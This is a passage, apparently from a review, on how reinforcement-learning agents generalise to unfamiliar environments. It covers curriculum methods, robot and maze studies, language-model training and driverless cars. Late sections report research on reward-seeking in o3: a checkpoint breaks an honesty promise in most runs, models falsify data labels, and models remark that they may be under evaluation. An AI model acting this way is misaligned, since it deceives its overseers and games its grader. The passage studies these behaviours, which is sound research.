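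The second theorem concerns minimax regret. If a policy's worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest achievable, its average return in deployment is within $\varepsilon$ of the best, whatever mixture of levels it meets there. Its regret on that mixture cannot exceed its worst-case regret, because the teacher could have chosen the same mixture. The lowest achievable worst-case regret is 0, because an agent that can see the whole level could in principle play every level optimally. In the example, the teacher would pick mazes with the cheese away from the corner, where the corner policy's regret is close to 1. The corner policy therefore does not meet the theorem's condition, and any policy that does loses at most 0.02 in deployment.

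Neither theorem predicts what a real training run will produce. The first shows that a bad policy can pass, but leaves out the learner's inductive bias, which might favour the cheese anyway. The second assumes that training has met a much stricter standard, a shortfall of 0.02 on the worst possible mixture of levels rather than on average. It also assumes that the teacher can build every level the agent will meet and always finds the worst ones. If the teacher's choice falls short of the worst case by up to $\eta$, the bound on the agent's shortfall grows to $\varepsilon+\eta$.

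### How rare the separating levels can be

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested these ideas in three grid worlds of 13 × 13 squares. They trained agents with PPO and varied the share of separating levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison. Each test used 256 new separating levels, with no further training. Except at 0%, the test levels came from the same generator as the separating levels used in training. The experiment therefore mostly measured whether agents had learned from rare examples, which is easier than handling a kind of level they had never seen.

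In the corner maze, agents trained by domain randomisation kept going to the corner until about 10% of the training levels distinguished reaching the corner from reaching the intended goal. With every regret-based method, agents learned the intended goal when only 1% of the levels did so, and some methods needed even fewer. The teachers in these methods, which choose the training levels, had found the distinguishing levels and replayed them far more often than they occurred in the original distribution. The agents that failed still did well in ordinary mazes and reached the corner in the test mazes, so they could still navigate but had learned the wrong goal.

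The 10% threshold is specific to the task. In a second maze, where the cheese normally sat on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, domain randomisation needed only about 1%. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough to make a large difference in CoinRun.

ACCEL did better than PLR because it could make many variations of a separating level once it had found one. When the researchers gave it exact regret values, its agents learned the right goal in all three environments at every positive share of separating levels tried, down to one level in 100,000. In these experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls and the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. In a further experiment, the edits could also move the cheese, and agents learned the right goal even when the original distribution contained no separating levels.

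That last result comes closest to what designers need when they don't know which regularity an agent will exploit, but someone still had to include the cheese's position among the things an edit could change. If the teacher could only add and remove walls, the cheese would stay in the corner, and training would never expose an agent's reliance on finding it there.

The regret-based methods took about 80 minutes per run in the two cheese mazes, compared with 40 for domain randomisation, because scoring levels required additional play. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one maze, some of the agents trained with these methods still failed at particular positions.

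### When the regret estimate is wrong

The third environment was a version of Keys and Chests, in which agents had learned to collect more keys than they needed. Ordinary levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and separating levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Here, ACCEL with a practical regret estimate did worse than domain randomisation.

The estimated regret was the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level minus its current average return. Suppose an agent wastes so much time on keys that it has never opened more than one of the three chests. If it now opens one every time, its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, but a good policy would open all three, so the agent's true regret is about 2. The teacher therefore discards the level that would have corrected the habit. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think this happened because an agent rarely gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce.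 Editing probably made matters worse by filling the buffer with variations of levels that had misleadingly high scores.

ACCEL also succeeded in this environment when it used exact regret. The researchers' program calculated exact regret by comparing 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every level. This is feasible in a small grid but not for most tasks people would want to train an agent on.

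The approach also depends on the reward being right in the rare levels. A programmer might check the reward code only in mazes with the cheese in the corner, and miss that it rewards the mouse for reaching the corner rather than the cheese. A mouse that goes to the corner would then have no regret in any maze. Regret measures how far an agent falls short of the best possible score under the reward as written, so the teacher can't use it to detect a mistake in the reward itself. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in rare levels.

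### Levels that offer nothing more to learn

An agent can have high regret and still be unable to improve. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. The best it can do is choose at random, which earns 0 on average. A policy that knew which maze it was in would earn 1, so the agent's regret is 1 in both mazes and training can't reduce it.

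The other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, so regret there never exceeds 0.9. A teacher that selects levels with the highest regret will keep choosing the T-mazes, and the agent will stop learning. The agent could fail every ordinary maze and still have a minimax regret policy.

This also weakens the second theorem. When the agent cannot see the whole level, Abdel Sadek and colleagues have to add a term to the permitted shortfall. This term is the lowest achievable worst-case regret minus the lowest regret achievable on the deployment levels. If the agent in this example meets only ordinary mazes in deployment, the term is 1 − 0 = 1. That is more than the 0.9 it could earn there, so the guarantee would hold even if the agent earned nothing.

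Beukman and colleagues address this by refining the objective in stages. Once the agent has learned the best response to the T-mazes, they fix its behaviour in every situation that could arise there. They then remove those levels from the teacher's choices and train the agent on whichever remaining levels have the highest regret. They prove that each stage leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged and never increases the worst regret on the rest. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, kept learning after standard regret-based training had stalled, and did significantly better in settings with a lot of unavoidable regret.

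Under the refinement, if an ordinary maze looks like a T-maze at first, the agent must treat it as one, even when another action would be better. The researchers acknowledge that continuing until the teacher has used every level is infeasible in practice.

### Choosing levels the agent sometimes solves

A more practical objection is that the usual estimates do not measure regret. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) examined two of them in a simulated robot navigation task. Positive value loss measures how far the agent's results exceed its critic's predictions. Maximum Monte Carlo subtracts the critic's prediction from the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. When the researchers tested a trained agent on 2,500 levels, from ones it never solved to ones it always solved, the scores tended to rise with its success rate. Teachers were therefore using much of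 the training on levels the agent had already mastered. This is probably because the robot observes little of its surroundings, so its critic makes poor predictions. Exact regret worked well where the researchers could calculate it.

One method selects training levels by learnability, defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate on a level. A level the agent solves half the time scores 0.25, one it solves 90% of the time scores 0.09, and one it always or never solves scores 0. By default, the method tests the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and fills half of each training batch from these and half with random levels. It beat domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL in four sets of environments. The researchers measured robustness by each agent's worst results in a zero-shot, in-distribution test on 10,000 new, solvable random levels.

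Learnability may be a poor guide to which mazes to train on when an agent has learned a proxy goal. A mouse that always goes to the corner never reaches cheese placed elsewhere, so those mazes score 0, the same as impossible ones. If it reaches the cheese by chance 5% of the time, they score 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, still far below the 0.25 of an ordinary maze that it solves half the time, even though its true regret on them would be close to 1. The random half of each batch would still include such mazes, but no more often than domain randomisation does. Abdel Sadek and colleagues noted in 2025 that nobody had studied learnability in connection with goal misgeneralisation.

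*Dreaming in Code* selects levels by learnability, whereas Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) developed a new regret estimate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*. They found that existing estimates miss challenging levels, especially in larger environments. Their estimate outperformed the existing ones, and combining it with a new level generator gave the largest advantage in large environments.

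### Starting easy

Any method that keeps changing the levels also makes training less predictable. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the levels determine what the agent learns, and the agent's results determine the next levels. A simpler option is to rank the levels by difficulty in advance and have the agent work through them in order.

In *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and Chen (2026) present PATH, a training method meant to carry over to new layouts. They arrange levels in a graph with arrows leading from easier levels to harder ones, for example from a maze to the same maze with up to five more blocks. The agent follows many random paths through the graph, moving to the next level once its return on the current one passes a threshold. After it has finished enough paths, a second phase uses positive value loss to focus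 training on areas where it still has more to learn.

Liu and Chen tested PATH on mazes and on a two-legged walker that crosses rough ground, gaps and stairs. The table gives the share of 1,000 random levels that agents solved zero-shot.

| Training method | Mazes | Walker terrains |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 95.0% | 1% |
| PLR | 97.7% | 2% |
| ACCEL | 97.6% | 4% |
| PATH | 99.4% | 11% |

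The random mazes were too easy to separate the methods clearly. On ten difficult hand-designed mazes, PATH solved 98% on average, and PLR and ACCEL solved about 80%. PATH never reached its second phase in the maze experiments, so its advantage came from the order of the levels, not from estimating regret. In the walker experiments, both phases helped.

PATH requires an ordering that someone already knows. Ordering by difficulty also does not necessarily remove a bias in the environment, such as an exit that is always on the right.

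Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas (2026), in *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?*, compared 14 training methods on five simulated four-legged robots. They used the same learning algorithm throughout and ran each method five times per robot, for 350 runs in all. Eight numbers described each terrain, including its slope, the height of its stairs and the width of its gaps. The robots could not see the ground ahead. They were tested zero-shot, meaning without further training, on random terrains at a quarter of full difficulty and on seven kinds of structured terrain, such as staircases and trenches, that were held out from training.

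The table gives success rates for two of the robots. The terrain curriculum, a standard method in robotics, moves a robot to more difficult terrain when it succeeds and to easier terrain when it travels only a short distance.

| Training method | Go1, random | Go1, held-out | Barkour, random | Barkour, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Domain randomisation, easy levels only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
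| Terrain curriculum | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |
| PLR (robust) | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| PLR scored by learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
| ACCEL | 53.7% | 45.1% | 54.7% | 38.3% |

Much of the apparent benefit of a sophisticated teacher on the random terrains came from easy levels. Domain randomisation restricted to easy levels beat ACCEL on those terrains, although ACCEL also starts from easy levels and then selects and edits them. On the held-out terrains, training on easy levels alone was not enough. It did almost as well as the terrain curriculum on the random terrains but was 14.5 percentage points behind it on Barkour.

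Ordinary domain randomisation trained agents at full difficulty, which partly explains its low scores on gentler ground. But it was not among the best methods at full difficulty on any of the five robots either. The terrain curriculum was among the best in 13 of the 20 comparisons and ACCEL in 11. No method was among the best in every comparison. On three robots, the method that led on random terrain did not lead on held-out terrain, so a researcher who tested only on new random terrain would have picked the wrong method for held-out terrain.

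These tests measure how well a robot handles the terrain it walks on, not whether it can find a route through an unfamiliar building. None of the terrains included a misleading goal.

### Very large collections of tasks

Another approach is to vary so much at once that few regularities remain. DeepMind's XLand, introduced in 2021, generates three-dimensional worlds, games and other players. DeepMind tested the trained agents zero-shot on games held out from training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. A successor agent, Ada, had several attempts at each new task and improved from one to the next, so its results measure fast learning as well as transfer. Ada also received a description of the goal and the environment's rules, which removes some of the uncertainty an agent would normally face in an unfamiliar place.

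Kinetix, which Matthews, Beukman and colleagues introduced in 2024, generates tens of millions of two-dimensional physics tasks in which an agent controls motors and thrusters to bring two particular shapes into contact. The trained agent could solve some tasks designed by people without practising on them first. When the researchers let it practise on individual tasks, it learned considerably better than an agent starting from scratch.

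Such results show that broad training can produce skills that work in new arrangements, but they are less informative about which shortcuts an agent has learned. The levels that would expose a shortcut may be as rare among millions of tasks as they are in the corner maze, and nobody can inspect every task.

### Practising on self-set goals

Designers can also let the agent choose its own goals. Pappalardo (2026), in *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration*, trained agents without any external reward in XLand-MiniGrid, a simplified grid version of XLand. In each new grid, a separate policy explores first and earns reward for reaching situations that the main agent would find hard to reproduce. The program picks one of these situations as a goal, and the main agent has several episodes to achieve it, remembering what happened in earlier ones. The program prefers goals with a predicted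 failure rate between 10% and 90% in the later episodes, so training favours goals that the agent can reach after some practice.

Most of the experiments kept the same grid size and number of rooms throughout. To test agents on new structures, Pappalardo trained them in grids with four rooms and then tested them on standard tasks from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. The agents had 20 practice episodes on each task before Pappalardo measured their performance. Their weights did not change, but they could use their memory of those episodes, so this was not a zero-shot test.

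The table compares self-set goals defined by how many objects of each kind the grid contains with goals defined by the agent's position and the exact state of the grid. The figures are average returns over four training runs.

| Task | Random actions | Object-count goals | Position goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Unlock a door and pick up an object | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
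| Cross an empty 16 × 16 room | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Find the goal among four rooms | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Find the key to a locked room | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The agents trained without a hand-written reward, but the skills that carried over still depended on how the designer defined a goal. Agents that practised changing the objects in a grid became good at opening doors, and agents that practised reaching positions became better at crossing open space. Neither kind did well when it had to search several rooms, even after 20 attempts.

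### Planning over a simplified map

An agent that plans can, in principle, work out a route through a maze it has never seen, as the Sokoban agents did up to a certain size. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) designed agents to plan with only the relevant parts of a problem. One uses an attention mechanism to select a few objects from the current state and predicts the effects of its actions on those alone. An unfamiliar arrangement of walls at the far end of the maze need not disrupt the plan if those walls do not affect the next few moves.

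Another agent, Skipper, builds a rough map of the level. It generates a few states worth reaching as points on the map and estimates how hard it is to get from one to another. It then plans a route through these points and follows it one stretch at a time. This divides a long journey through an unfamiliar maze into short ones that may resemble those it made in training. Zhao tested the agents without further training on grid worlds outside the training distribution, including agents trained on only 50 levels, and found that both kinds of abstraction improved generalisation.

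An imagined map can contain places that do not exist. Zhao found that most planning agents of this kind accept the targets they generate, even ones they could never reach, such as a position inside a sealed area. They also accept targets that are possible in the level but that they can no longer reach from their present state. Zhao trained a separate evaluator that estimates whether the agent can reach a target and rejects those that seem unreachable. This significantly improved several kinds of planning agent.

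The evaluator checks whether the agent can reach a target, but not whether the target is worth reaching. It would therefore not stop an agent from heading to the wrong side of the map if the agent had learned to value that side.

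## Language-model agents in environments they were not trained on

The maze, driving and robot agents mostly began with random weights and learned nearly everything from their training levels. A language-model agent begins with a network already trained on a vast amount of text. Lambert describes three stages of training in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (2026). The model first learns to predict text from the web. It is then trained on high-quality text and worked examples of reasoning to prepare it for the last stage, reinforcement learning. In much of that stage, a program checks the result, for example by running tests on code the model wrote. Lambert says that current training uses about a million environments and that reinforcement learning now generally takes more computing power than the first stage.

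These environments are websites, games, software tools and collections of code. They have no corridors, but they do have a structure that can change.

| In the maze | On a flight-booking website | Example of a structural shift |
|---|---|---|
| Where the walls and exit are | Which pages link to which, and the order of the results | The cheapest flight is no longer first in the list |
| The available moves | Buttons, search boxes and commands | A single search box replaces separate menus |
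| What happens after a move | The page or error message that comes back | The site rejects a date format it used to accept |
| The reward for reaching the exit | A program that checks the booking | The checker now also requires a refundable ticket |

If the cheapest flight is always listed first during training, an agent that clicks the first result earns the same reward as one that finds the cheapest flight. This is the same environment bias as always placing the exit on the right.

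Pretraining changes how likely an agent is to make this mistake. A language model has been trained on text about prices and sorted lists, so it may check the prices even if reinforcement learning never required it to. In terms of Ghosh and colleagues' argument about uncertainty, pretraining supplies some of the prior beliefs an agent needs in an unfamiliar level. It can also supply wrong ones, such as the belief that a game with a familiar name has its usual rules.

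### New questions and new environments

A language-model agent may improve on held-out tasks in an environment that differs little from the one it trained in. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained small models that can call a search tool before they answer. The share of held-out answers that exactly matched the reference answer was 0.092 without this training and 0.352 in the best result after it.

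The study compared three rewards. One gave credit only for an exact match, another gave partial credit for overlapping words, and the third combined partial credit with a reward for using the right format. The combined reward gave the best results in two of the three random seeds. In one of those two, the agent trained with partial credit alone collapsed between steps 130 and 190. But partial credit alone produced the 0.352 result in the remaining seed, which trained the longest, up to step 310. With only one long run, it is hard to say which reward is best.

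The gain shows that the agents learned something they could use on new questions, but a new question is more like a new maze from the same generator than a maze with its exit moved. The agents with partial credit also made fewer searches as their training reward rose. They may have become more efficient or come to rely on the first results being good enough. To tell these apart, researchers could move the useful document further down the search results, or limit the agents to two searches, and retest the agents without further training.

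A stronger experiment would also vary the number of training environments while keeping total training fixed. For example, researchers could train one agent on a single booking site and another on fifty, then test both on sites with different menus and rules. Comparing each agent's scores on these sites before and after reinforcement learning would show whether the training helped, harmed or made no difference.

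Vinitsky argues in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (2026) that every paper proposing a new algorithm implicitly makes a claim about generalisation. People care about a score on Atari or on school mathematics problems because they expect the improvement to carry over to some other problem, which the paper usually leaves unnamed. Vinitsky calls this unnamed problem the hidden challenge problem, and thinks that variants of PPO are still in heavy use after a decade because there is no agreed way to turn benchmark scores into a ranking of algorithms. For a language-model agent, the hidden problem is often a customer's own software, which no benchmark contains.

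### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tries to test directly how agents handle unfamiliar environments. It consists of small turn-based games on coloured grids. The agent gets no instructions, so it has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. The scoring takes into account how many actions the agent needs compared with people, so an agent that finds the answer by trying everything is penalised.

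Each game has several levels. The agent has to discover the rules on the first level and can then apply them to new arrangements on later ones, so results for each level can separate these two abilities. An agent that fails the first level may never have understood the game, while one that solves the first and fails the second may have found a sequence of moves that worked only on the first. A single overall score doesn't distinguish these two problems from each other or from trouble reading the grid.

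As with Pappalardo's agents, memory of earlier attempts can help, so the score reflects learning within the game as well as transfer from training.

### When nobody knows what the model has read

Outsiders don't know what was in the pretraining text of most leading language models, so they can't be sure that a held-out game is new to the model. The text may have included the game's rules, its source code or a player's guide. Researchers who hold out mazes, by contrast, know that the agent has never seen them. In the taxi-map study, the researchers also knew every route their models had trained on.

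Comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning only partly solves this problem. Suppose a model was trained on text that includes a guide to a held-out game, but it plays badly because it stops after a few moves. Reinforcement learning in other games trains it to keep playing, and its score rises from 10% to 60%. The training helped in a game it did not include, but the improvement may come from better use of the guide and might vanish in a game that nobody has written about.

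A model is less likely to have seen a game in training if the game was written after training ended or has been kept private, as the ARC Prize Foundation does with part of ARC-AGI-3. Even so, a new game can still be Sokoban with different colours. Changing one rule of a known game is a better test of whether an agent relies on memory. If Sokoban's boxes can be pulled as well as pushed, a memorised solution still works but is no longer the shortest. If they can only be pulled, the memorised solution fails, so an agent that adapts must be doing more than reciting it. An agent that fails may have relied on something from pretraining or on a habit from reinforcement learning, so the test should also be run on the model as it was before reinforcement learning.

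When a model's training data is public, researchers can check more directly whether it includes the test game by searching the text. But a search finds copies and close paraphrases much more easily than it finds a different game with the same underlying structure.

### Which habits reinforcement learning spreads

A pretrained model can produce many kinds of behaviour before reinforcement learning starts, so the training works partly by making some of them more common and others rarer. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a language model from the company Reflection AI, uses ideas from population genetics to predict which behaviours will spread. It reports that a behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning helps predict its frequency afterwards, though the frequency can still change dramatically. Also accounting for how much more reward the behaviour earns than its alternatives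 gave better predictions.

Their training method makes several attempts at each task and compares every attempt's reward with the average for the group. If a fraction $p$ of the attempts show some behaviour, and $\bar{A}$ is their mean advantage over the group, each batch of training increases the behaviour's weight by

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot p\cdot\bar{A}$$

where $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that depends on the training recipe. The weight $\theta$ is on a logarithmic scale, so equal increases multiply the behaviour's odds by equal factors.

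Suppose attempts with the behaviour earn one standard deviation more than the rest. Because they also raise the group average, their advantage over it is $1-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of attempts that show the behaviour. The increase in the behaviour is then proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 when 1% of attempts show it and 0.25 when half do, so it spreads about 25 times as fast once it is common. A behaviour that never appears gets no reinforcement, however much reward it would have earned. The paper compares predicted reward gains with the actual gains in 318 training runs.

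This kind of selection acts on behaviour and does not determine what produces it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes very different motives that people have proposed for future AI systems, including a desire for reward itself, a mix of habits tied to particular contexts, and almost any long-term goal. One argument for each is that an AI with that motive would behave in ways that training reinforces.

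### Variety favours whatever works everywhere

More varied training should weaken habits that suit only one website or game. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines what replaces them. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. A trait could be checking one's work or trying to please the grader, which is the program or model that scores the agent's output. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

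As a simplified example, suppose an agent is trained with 10,000 updates. On a single booking site, all of them can reinforce a trick such as "click the first result". With 100 equally common sites that each reward a different trick, at most 100 updates reinforce each trick, while all 10,000 still reinforce a strategy that works on every site. "Read the request carefully and do what it asks" is such a strategy, and so is "work out what the checker looks for and provide that". Training on varied sites therefore removes the narrow tricks but does not determine which of these two strategies the agent learns.

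In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking reasoning could be made rarer at the start of training and still dominate by the end if the variety of environments increased enough. With starting probability and variety both plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between runs where it dominated and runs where it didn't was roughly a straight line, so each tenfold drop in the starting probability could be offset by multiplying the variety by about the same factor each time. The model is far simpler than a real training run, and *Physics of RL* presents the link between variety and reward-seeking as a hypothesis.

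### Measuring reward-seeking in o3

An agent that does what its developers want behaves the same as one that does what its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the CoinRun agent that ran right. Moving the coin showed whether that agent had learned to reach the coin or to run right. To tell whether a language model follows its developers or its grader, the researchers changed what the model believed about its grader.

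1. They wrote two sets of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are the other way round.
2. They trained one copy of the model on each set, so that the two copies held opposite beliefs.
3. They gave both copies the same task, with no mention of these preferences.
4. They measured how far the copies' behaviour differed in the direction of the grader's supposed wishes.

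The preferences could have been stated in the prompt, but a capable model might not believe them or might realise it was being tested. GPT-5.5, for instance, treated one such prompt as a test and submitted the code that users were said to prefer.

Højmark and colleagues applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. In one coding task, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

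| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference between the two rates is more reliable than either rate alone. Both sets of documents pushed the early version's rate well below its previous level, probably because the amount of text about honesty made honesty more prominent. The late version's rate stayed near its previous level when the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing, and dropped only when the model believed the opposite.

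A set of 14 coding tests suggests that the late version had become more responsive to graders in particular, rather than just absorbing the documents more thoroughly. In these tests, the documents gave various pairs of authorities opposing preferences on harmless matters of style, such as single or double quotation marks. When one of the two was the grader, the model's tendency to side with it rose on average over the run, though by different amounts in different tests. When neither was the grader, the model's preferences changed comparatively little.

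Reward-seeking can also spread from one kind of task to others. The open model gpt-oss-120b shifted its behaviour towards the grader's supposed preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

These results fit the prediction about varied training but do not test it, because the o3 experiment compared less training with more, not few environments with many. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, that did not find the effect. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so it isn't clear which difference matters. Training copies of one open model on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, with the same total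 compute, would test the prediction directly.

### Why moving the coin would not help

Højmark and colleagues doubt that the CoinRun remedy, adding levels where the habit loses reward, would work for reward-seeking. A model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward earns as much as one that does the task for its own sake when the grader rewards the intended behaviour, and more when the grader makes a mistake. Choosing levels by regret would not help either, because such a model would have zero regret.

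The difference would appear in environments with no grader, or with one that the model misjudges. If nobody is scoring the work, a model that has learned to satisfy a scorer has no goal to pursue, and the score no longer keeps its behaviour in line with its developers' intentions. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context. A model might reason about graders in a coding task that resembles its training environments but not in ordinary conversation, so test results from one setting might not apply to the other.

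OpenAI describes how a model can misjudge what a grader rewards. In a safety test where it should refuse dangerous instructions, the model may correctly recognise that it is being tested but wrongly conclude that following every instruction earns the reward, because that rule earned reward elsewhere. By the end of capabilities-focused training, the reasoning about tests and rewards was sometimes so elaborate that OpenAI's researchers struggled to tell whether the model thought it was in training.

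Unlike a maze agent, a language model can notice signs that it is being tested and act on them, which complicates every held-out test of such agents. When Apollo Research tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* reports that in 41% to 51% of samples, Astra remarked that it might be in an evaluation. Apollo had only three days for the tests, and concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

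## What deployed vehicles and robots show

Records of deployed cars and robots come from actual use, so they largely avoid the problem that a language model may behave differently when it recognises a test. They cover real streets and terrain, where the machines' mistakes can injure people, and include hazards that no researcher thought to put in a simulator.

These records are much weaker evidence about why a system succeeded or failed. The operator can keep its vehicles away from places where they do badly. It also keeps updating the software, so better driving in a new city may come from an update rather than the earlier version's ability to transfer. Outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, so they can't be sure that a street was new to the system.

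Driverless cars also learn only partly by reinforcement learning. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how the company, Alphabet's driverless taxi business, trains its cars. The driving model practises in a simulator, where it receives rewards or penalties. It also trains on improved versions of poor driving that a program has flagged on real roads. The company used to rely heavily on recordings of human drivers. Waymo also uses large models to train the smaller ones that run in the cars, and separate software in each car checks every planned path. Any of these could be the reason a Waymo car handles an unfamiliar junction well.

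### How a driverless service enters a city

By September 2026, Waymo was open to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo robotaxi rides are now open to the public in Denver* (Holt, 2026). Waymo prepares for a new city in roughly this order.

1. **Mapping.** Specialists drive mapping cars through the area by hand, as FOX 5 DC's *Waymo begins mapping in Northern Virginia amid autonomous vehicle push* describes. The resulting maps include lane merges, stop signs and crossings, so a car approaching a junction has information about which other drivers must stop, as Waymo (2020) explained.
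2. **Supervised driving.** The cars drive themselves with a safety driver behind the wheel.
3. **Comparison and adjustment.** Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) describes comparing the cars' performance with an established baseline, looking for local peculiarities and refining the software where necessary. The company reports that each new city requires fewer of these changes.
4. **Driverless trips for employees.** In July 2026, Waymo's *From the road* (2026) announced this stage for Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. Three of the four had opened to the public by the start of September.
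5. **Expansion.** The service area then grows. In October, the journalist Fred Lambert (2026), in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, reported one such round of growth.

The map removes much of the structural shift before the first driverless trip. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as one more input, alongside the sensors. It lets the onboard computer devote its processing to whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Like the CORAL agent with its list of route points, the car does not have to work out the road network from sensor data.

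Waymo also limits where and when its cars drive. Its *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), filed with California's regulator, covers all road types and speed limits, day and night, rain and fog, but excludes driverless operation when snow or ice is widespread on the road. Waymo can impose further limits at certain times or around certain road features. In the filing, the company describes its technology as "highly transferable to new environments", but commits to a thorough validation process before driverless operation in any new area.

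Waymo reports that its cars have 11 times fewer serious-injury collisions than human drivers. This is good evidence that the combination of maps, limits, checks and learned driving is safe, but it doesn't measure zero-shot generalisation, because the cars were driving in cities that Waymo had already mapped and tested. A more direct measure would compare how often safety drivers had to take over during the first week in a new city with how often they had to in an established city where the cars ran the same software.

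### Driving in a city without a detailed map

The British company Wayve sends its cars to new cities without detailed maps. Its *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports on the first 90 cities of a programme meant to reach 500. A single model drove in all of them, with no retraining or rules for particular regions, and a person supervised every drive. The routes included mountain roads in Switzerland, highways in Montana and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

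The count of 90 cities overstates how many were new to the model. Wayve's test fleet had never driven in 62% of them, or about 56. But the company had a small amount of data from carmakers or other fleets for 47% of the 90 cities, and had no earlier data for only 14%. These two groups add up to 61%, so they are probably the 62% that were new to the fleet. Only about 13 cities would then count as strictly unseen, which is still a lot more than most research tests include.

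Wayve's cars logged over 10,000 hours, an average of about 110 hours per city, with half of that time in dense urban areas. Completing the programme does not show how reliably the cars drove, because the written announcement gives no rate of interventions by the supervisors. Wayve describes its model as learning from a large collection of driving data, and the announcement does not mention reinforcement learning.

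By February 2026, Wayve (2026) had reported zero-shot driving in more than 500 cities in a single year. Earlier, after the company expanded to the United States in late 2024, its model approached its British performance with 500 hours of additional American data, Autonomous Vehicle International reported. Learning that quickly is useful, but the need for extra data suggests that the model lost some performance when it moved between countries.

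One incident shows the kind of help a supervisor gives. During a demonstration ride in Detroit, reported by Tech Brew (2025), a construction worker gestured to the car at a junction. The safety operator gestured back, took the controls and drove on. We can't tell from a single ride how often this happens, or whether the car would eventually have managed alone.

In September 2026 Wayve and Uber began carrying passengers in London. The service covers the whole city except airports (Wayve, 2026), which is unusually broad for a launch. It started with 15 cars, all with safety drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026). A taxi driver told the reporter that about two weeks earlier, two autonomous cars had met face to face on a one-lane road near Tower Bridge, and neither could get out until its safety driver took over. The account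 doesn't identify the operator, and several companies were testing in London at the time.

Any policy that waits for the other driver to give way will have difficulty when two cars face each other in a narrow street. If both cars run the same software, they may both wait indefinitely. Self-play could in principle train agents to resolve such standoffs, provided the training maps included equally narrow streets and the agents did not all behave alike.

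Waymo reports driverless trips in places it has prepared, while Wayve reports supervised trips in many more places. Waymo's trips are stronger evidence of reliability, and Wayve's are stronger evidence of breadth. Comparing the two companies therefore doesn't show whether detailed maps are necessary. A direct test of what the map contributes would run the same car on the same unfamiliar streets with and without it, and count the interventions.

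### Closed lanes, flood water and dark traffic lights

A familiar city can also change suddenly. Waymo has documented several failures of this kind, two of them in recall filings with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns freeway construction, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns flooding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) describes a third failure, during a power cut in San Francisco.

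| Change to the road | What the cars did | Cause given by Waymo |
|---|---|---|
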